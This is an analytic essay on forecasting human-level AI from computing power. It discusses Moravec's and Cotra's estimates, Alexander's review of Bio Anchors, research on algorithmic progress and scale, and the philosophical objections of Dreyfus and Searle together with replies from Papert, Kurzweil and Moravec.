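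In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the researcher Carl Shulman defended the forecasters' attention to hardware. He thought hardware explained more of the progress because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few orders of magnitude. Faster machines also help researchers find better algorithms by letting them run more experiments.

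Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern software would have won that championship on about a fiftieth of the computing budget, while modern hardware would have cut the budget by far more than a factor of 1,000. By this measure, hardware mattered much more. But software mattered more if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old program could hardly have reached it on any machine. The share of progress that came from software therefore depends on the level of performance chosen.

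### One lifetime of computing

A simple multiplication turns an estimate of the brain's speed into an estimate of the computing needed to train a mind. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure:

- 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ gives a total of 10²³. Imitating every neuron with a deep network raises the estimate to 2 × 10²¹ and the total to 2 × 10³⁰, which is far beyond any training run so far.

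OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, passed Moravec's version of the lifetime total, taking about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Google's PaLM passed Carlsmith's in 2022. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the usual six operations per parameter per token. PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, but it got about four in ten grade-school maths problems wrong. GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty lifetimes by Carlsmith's estimate. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam but in the bottom 5 percent on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

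None of these was a human-level AI, so a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the algorithms of the time. One reason is that the models learned much less from each example than people do. At 30,000 words a day, a person takes in about 330 million words in 30 years, and PaLM was trained on more than a thousand times as many. However, the first programs with broad abilities appeared within a few years of the date the lifetime calculation suggests, so someone who relied on it in 2010 would have forecast better than most.

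AI abilities have stayed uneven even as hardware has grown far past parity with the brain. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, AI systems in early 2026 could do most tasks that take a person a few seconds, were making progress on tasks that take hours, and were close to managing tasks that take a day. Later models have gone further. From a count of operations per second alone, we would not expect the length of a task to matter so much.

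### Bio Anchors

In her 2020 report, Cotra tried to answer many of these objections by adding what Moravec had left out. She estimated the training compute for "transformative AI" in several ways, which she called biological anchors. For some, she assumed a neural network about as large as the brain and estimated how many examples it would need to learn from, depending on whether it had to plan over seconds, weeks or years. For another, she added up all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, most of it in nematode worms. She averaged the anchors, weighting each by how plausible she found it. Then she projected the price of computing, the amount companies would spend, and algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result.

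Cotra's best guess was that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought this was badly wrong. He wrote that the same rate in the past would have had two consequences, both of which he found absurd. Someone using only 2017 methods should have been able to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice its compute. Someone using 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute AlphaGo used.

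Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and found the main error in the same place. He drew on a comparison by John Crox, who checked a later version of her model, by Tom Davidson, against data from Epoch AI. The two forecasts had expected about the same growth:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
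| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Over five years, "effective" compute grows about 600-fold at the forecast rate and about 140,000-fold at the measured rate. Alexander describes the distance from 2020 to human-level AI as roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at the forecast rate and 12 at the measured rate. Crox got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model.

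Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, or about 68 percent progress a year. She lowered this to about 30 percent because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for transformative AI. Alexander thinks the study gave her too low a figure, because the 2012 program was an easy target by then and progress is faster on harder ones.

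Alexander finds the episode encouraging for forecasters, because correcting one number would nearly have fixed the forecast. He also argues that the strange anchors did little harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and the model gives almost the same date with only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that plans over hours or days.

This is too generous in places. If a method produces some absurd estimates that cancel out, that is no reason to trust the ones in the middle. The corrected date of 2030 isn't much of a success either, because a forecast can match the current mood, as Alexander says this one does, and still be wrong.

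David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the review, found another weakness, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had assumed that AI algorithms were a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons don't depend on the state of AI in 2020, so they would have led to much the same estimate 20 years earlier or later, despite completely different algorithms.

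Progress may also have departed from the path that Cotra projected. Around 2024, developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which uses more compute each time the model runs. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. But GPT-4 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, while rough estimates suggest that GPT-5 took only two or three times as much as GPT-4. At least some of the recent progress came from a source that Cotra's model had no term for.

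### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

Alexander's correction treats algorithms and hardware as separate causes whose effects multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that they are not separate. It starts from an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tries to identify the inventions responsible.

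"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" trained small models with and without each improvement and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction because their effects overlapped. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements the paper had not tested raised the total for small models to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain previously estimated for 2012 to 2023.

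Much of the missing progress appeared when they made the models bigger. The most important change was from the LSTM, the standard language network of the early 2010s, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments the transformer's advantage grew steadily with the amount of compute. They extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023 and less than a thousandth of what GPT-4 took:

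- LSTM to early transformer: 352 times
- better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training data: 3.7 times
- everything else: 2.6 times
- all together: about 3,360 times

The first two depend on scale and account for 88 percent of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. This leaves a 6.5-fold gap. Gundlach and colleagues think it could come from better data or from many small inventions they did not test.

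The largest transformer Gundlach's team trained had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. With an extrapolation this long, a small error in the measured trend would change the 352 a good deal. They also left out reinforcement learning and other methods that became important after 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the original estimate, directly contradicts their result. It looked for improvements that grow with scale and judged their effect negligible. But it inferred progress from the published results of many different models, while Gundlach's team trained the old and new designs side by side, which is better evidence on this point.

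If they are right, some of the threefold yearly gain that Alexander credits to algorithms happened only because companies kept buying more chips. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger transformers, all with the same design, that appears to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

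This supports Moravec more than his critics. An invention that works well only on a large machine can look unimpressive on a small one, so researchers with weak computers may test a good idea and drop it. That would explain some of the slow progress between 1960 and 1990, when the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at 1 MIPS. Yudkowsky's point still holds, because somebody had to invent the transformer, and no chart of chip prices showed that it would come in 2017.

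*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference in two formulas. In the usual model, capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the training compute, C = A × T. In an extreme version of Gundlach's finding, C = min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Suppose both start at 100. Raising A to 1,000 multiplies capability by ten in the usual model but has no effect in the extreme version unless compute grows too.

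The same paper suggests another explanation for the finding. Developers knew they would soon have bigger computers, so they may have looked for algorithms that work well on them. If so, researchers stuck with the computers of 2012 might have found better ways to use small machines, and a hardware shortage would have held AI back less than Gundlach's experiments suggest.

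## Is there something in intelligence that computing power cannot supply?

Critics who say that neurons are complicated or that software is slow to develop can still accept that a fast enough computer with the right program would be intelligent. Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, two philosophers at Berkeley, had deeper doubts. People often treat their arguments as one, but Dreyfus thought that AI programs would fail to behave intelligently, while Searle was willing to suppose that they would succeed but denied that running a program could give a machine a mind.

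### Rules and know-how

Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* that Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s when his students told him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation where his brother Stuart worked, then hired him to assess its AI research and released his hostile report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", in 1965.

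AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to symbols that stood for things in the world. Brey describes three assumptions behind this approach. The psychological assumption is that human minds work in the same way. The epistemological assumption is that people could write down everything they know as rules that hold in any context, whether or not their minds use such rules. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent elements for the rules to describe. Dreyfus's case against the epistemological assumption matters most to a forecaster, because an engineer who only wants intelligent behaviour needs that assumption but can do without the psychological one.

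The case starts from Stuart Dreyfus's account of how people learn a skill, which Hubert Dreyfus (1992) illustrates with chess in *What Computers Still Can't Do*. A beginner follows rules about controlling the centre and counting the value of the pieces. With experience, the player notices features such as a weak king side, and later chooses a goal and judges the position by it. A grandmaster simply sees the right move. Critics replied that the grandmaster must still be following rules unconsciously. Hubert Dreyfus answered that this is like supposing that anyone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

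Dreyfus thought common sense was a skill of the same kind. People who walk into a room ignore the dust unless they are janitors, and ignore the windows unless it is hot. A programmer could list facts about rooms, but would then have to specify when each fact matters, which takes more facts. Dreyfus imagined a baseball manager who sends in a batter with a lower average than the man he replaces. The new batter does better in day games like this one, but worse against left-handed pitchers like the one he is about to face. A computer can keep supplying statistics like these, but somebody still has to see which ones apply.

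Douglas Lenat tried to prove Dreyfus wrong with Cyc, a project to write down millions of everyday facts, such as that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Lenat gave it a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus expected people to give up hope of building broad intelligence this way by the end of the century, and he was largely right. Programs did later acquire a good deal of common sense, but they learned it from data.

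### The first step fallacy

Dreyfus also objected to the way AI researchers predicted success. He took the idea of a "first step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat early success as evidence that the same path leads to the goal. Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards flight to the moon" (quoted in White 2019, *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*). In 2012 he made the same argument against forecasts of the singularity, a predicted time when machines overtake human intelligence and transform human life.

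Moravec has a partial defence, because he estimated the distance to his goal as well as his progress towards it. Dreyfus could still say that he measured the wrong thing. A monkey that climbs taller and taller trees also gets measurably closer to the moon, but it can't get there by climbing trees. The fallacy only shows that progress may stop short of the goal, however. To conclude that progress in AI will stop short, we need a separate reason, such as the argument about know-how.

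### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a long and furious memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). His best argument is that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, and never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity could do. Dreyfus's theory, Papert wrote, "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'".

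Papert thought AI faced four kinds of barrier: things that no finite machine can do, gaps in current theory, lack of money, and lack of talented people. He expected an intelligent program to need a lot of knowledge and therefore to be large, so he considered the shortages of money and people the main obstacles. One of his examples of what researchers could not afford was a billion bits of memory, or 125 megabytes.

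Papert also accused Dreyfus of holding machines to a superhuman standard. Dreyfus had pointed out that almost anything might decide a horse race, including the horse's allergies or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A machine cannot check every such fact, so it will sometimes miss the one that matters, but Papert replied that any human gambler will too.

Chess was an embarrassment for Dreyfus. He wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", and later lost badly to a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT in a game that Papert arranged. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. But he had also listed chess among the activities in which significant progress would need an entirely different kind of computer, and Deep Blue, a very fast computer of the ordinary kind, later beat Kasparov.

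Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, are kinder to Dreyfus. They credit him with foreseeing that the optimism of the 1960s would fade, often for the right reasons, such as the difficulty of ambiguous language. They contrast him with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, who were the best experts available and expected ten people to make a significant advance in a single summer. Dreyfus had no expertise in computing, but his forecast was better. He was overconfident, however, in concluding that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines with digital computers, and he did not foresee that researchers would find new methods.

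Papert was right that much larger computers would overcome many of the obstacles Dreyfus described. But they mostly did so by running programs that learned. The hand-written symbolic programs Papert was defending never acquired broad intelligence.

### Does the argument apply to programs that learn?

A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed this, because networks might show that intelligent behaviour does not require a theory of the world. But they doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and a network may settle on one that no person would choose. Hubert Dreyfus later illustrated this with a story, possibly a legend, about an army network that learned to pick out photographs of a forest with tanks in it. The network had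 actually learned to recognise shadows, because the army had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty forest on a cloudy one.

The brothers suggested that a network might generalise like a person only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions, and had a humanlike body that could get hurt. This objection is much less precise than the one about rules. They gave reasons to think a body helps people see what matters, but no reason why a network could not learn to do the same from enough examples.

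By 1992 some of Dreyfus's doubts were about hardware. A program could learn which features of a situation matter by keeping statistics on how each one affects the outcome. But some features matter only in combination, and 100 features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 10³⁰ combinations of all sizes. Dreyfus thought the brain's synapses could store statistics on a scale "far beyond current or foreseeable computers". He called learning by trial and error a small step in the right direction, and gave limited computer memory as one reason not to expect much progress soon. Moravec could have agreed with most of this, but he expected computers to reach that scale.

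Modern language models learn what is relevant in context. A transformer turns each word into lists of numbers, then multiplies these lists to score how much each word should affect the interpretation of another. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that this appears to solve the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified, but objects that transformers calculate relevance without caring about it. This objection matters for a forecast of what machines can do only if a program has to care to keep finding the right facts in new situations.

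*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that engineers have begun to use language models in robots, which brings AI much closer to theories that root the mind in bodily skill. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) grants that models such as OpenVLA and pi-0 learn from real robot movements as well as from images and language. But it argues that they learn in the wrong order, because they start with concepts from language and then use them to control a body, whereas human concepts grow out of bodily experience. That may be true, but the order affects a forecast of human-level AI only if it limits what the robot can eventually do. *What General Intelligence Requires* itself rates the need for a body as more contested than the need for causal reasoning.

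### Proofs and driverless cars

Armstrong and colleagues distinguished problems that can be solved by "grind", meaning hard work and resources, from problems that require insight. They gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that might need insight. If building AI were as hard as proving it, they wrote, forecasts of when AI would arrive would be much less reliable. By 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. Nobody can find such a proof by checking every possible sequence of steps, so the search needs some way to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. This is close to the ability that Dreyfus thought explicit rules could not capture.

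Dreyfus had a partial answer to this kind of success. In 1992 he pointed out that a programmer can easily specify what counts as winning a game, but no simple rule scores ordinary human behaviour. Mathematics is like a game in this respect, because a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid. A program can therefore practise on a huge number of problems and have each proof checked reliably.

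Driving is a harder test for AI because it combines bodily skill with social conventions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published comparisons in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though the cars have no human needs or fear of getting hurt. But in November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. Most human drivers would have understood at once why the patrol cars were there. Dreyfus would have expected this kind of mistake, because the right response depended on understanding what other people were doing and why.

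Papert's complaint about superhuman standards applies here too, because people also drive into places they shouldn't. The crash figures count heavily against the claim that skilled behaviour requires a human body and human concerns. The freeway incidents support the weaker claim that a machine can be much better than people on average and still fail where almost any person would succeed. Other current AI systems have similarly uneven abilities. More data and computing power may or may not remove such failures, and we can't predict which from Dreyfus's argument.

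### Searle's Chess Room

In his 1999 review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books, Searle assumes for the sake of argument that computers will become as fast and as capable as Kurzweil predicts. He then argues that their speed and abilities have no bearing on whether they will be conscious.

Searle's main example is a man who does not know how to play chess and sits in a locked room. People outside pass him symbols that stand for a position on a chessboard. He looks the symbols up in a rule book and passes back the ones it prescribes. If the book is good enough, he wins his games and the people outside conclude that he understands chess, though he does not know that the symbols have anything to do with it. Since the man has done everything a computer does when it runs a chess program, Searle concludes that running the program does not make a computer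 understand chess either. This is a version of his Chinese Room argument from 1980, in which the man answers questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

This argument does not depend on speed. If the man worked a trillion times faster, he would win more games but still know nothing about chess. Searle therefore wrote that more computing power "moves us not one bit closer to creating a conscious machine".

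Searle also distinguishes between simulating a process and duplicating it. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach cannot digest a pizza, and he thinks a simulation of a brain is no more likely to produce consciousness. Using neural networks makes no difference to his argument, because an ordinary computer can carry out any computation they can. He accepts that an artificial brain made of other materials could be conscious if it duplicated a real brain's power to cause consciousness. But nobody knows how the brain does this, and we won't find out by building faster chips.

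A simulated stomach doesn't digest any food, but a simulated pocket calculator produces correct sums, just as a real one does. The stomach comparison therefore doesn't settle the disagreement between Searle and Kurzweil, which is about whether consciousness is more like digestion or more like arithmetic.

Searle makes the more radical claim that computation, like money, depends on how people interpret things. A piece of paper is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one, whereas molecules exist whatever anyone thinks about them. In his view, the voltages in a calculator amount to adding 2 and 2 only because people interpret them that way. If he is right, the brain does not have a number of operations per second in the way that it has a weight. Moravec's figure could still be a good estimate of how fast a computer must be to do the same work, which is enough for forecasting performance.

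### Where is the understanding?

In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil replied that the man in the room is only the central processor. He argued that the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. He pointed out that he understands English even though none of his neurons do. Searle answered that the man fails to understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings, and that the whole system has no way to do so either.

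Neither reply settles the matter. A system can have properties that its parts lack, so the man's lack of understanding does not prove that the system lacks it too. But Kurzweil's point about neurons shows only that understanding can belong to a whole system, not that this system has any.

Kurzweil also rejected the choice between simulation and duplication. He argued that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest a pizza, and he expected engineers to build similarly "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain. Searle thought this phrase obscured the problem. A pocket calculator, he argued, is functionally equivalent to a person in producing answers to sums, but not in producing the conscious thoughts that go with them.

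Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, argued that the understanding is in the changing pattern of symbols in the man's notes. He estimated that a person would need about 50,000 years of this work to produce one second of intelligent conversation. His own figure for the whole brain, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, implies about three million years at one instruction a second. Nobody can picture a process on that scale, so we should not put much trust in the intuition that nothing in the room understands. Searle replied to Kurzweil that billions of meaningless steps produce no more meaning than one does.

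Moravec also answered the claim that a computer's symbols mean something only to an observer. He argued that a machine that can attribute beliefs and feelings to others can also attribute them to itself, so it needs no outside observer. But attributing a feeling already involves having a thought about something. If symbols mean nothing until somebody interprets them, the machine's symbols for its own feelings mean nothing either.

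Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had each pointed out an awkward consequence of Moravec's view. If a mind is a pattern under the right interpretation, then the moving particles of a rock should contain one under a sufficiently elaborate interpretation. Moravec accepted this, but he thought the interpretations were too complex for people to use, so such minds could never affect us. But if rocks already contain minds, nobody needs 10¹⁴ instructions per second to create one. The computing power is needed only for a mind that people can talk to and put to work, so his forecast is again about performance.

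### What Searle's argument leaves standing

As Armstrong and colleagues note, Searle's argument sets no limit on what AI can do. But they derive a prediction, which Searle himself never made, from the intuition behind it. If understanding comes from brain-like machinery and behaving intelligently is harder without understanding, then a team that builds AI from brain-like components should be more likely to succeed than one that writes programs for ordinary computers. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge. The most capable AI systems since then have been programs running on digital chips, which counts against the prediction.

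If Searle is right, Moravec can still be right that machines will match human abilities, but he and Kurzweil are wrong to predict that machines will have minds because they run the right programs. Kurzweil also expected people to leave their brains behind and live on as software. On Searle's view, that software might carry on a person's work and conversations perfectly without experiencing anything. Tests of behaviour could not establish whether a machine was conscious, because Kurzweil expected machines to say that they were, and Searle could already program his computer to print the same words.
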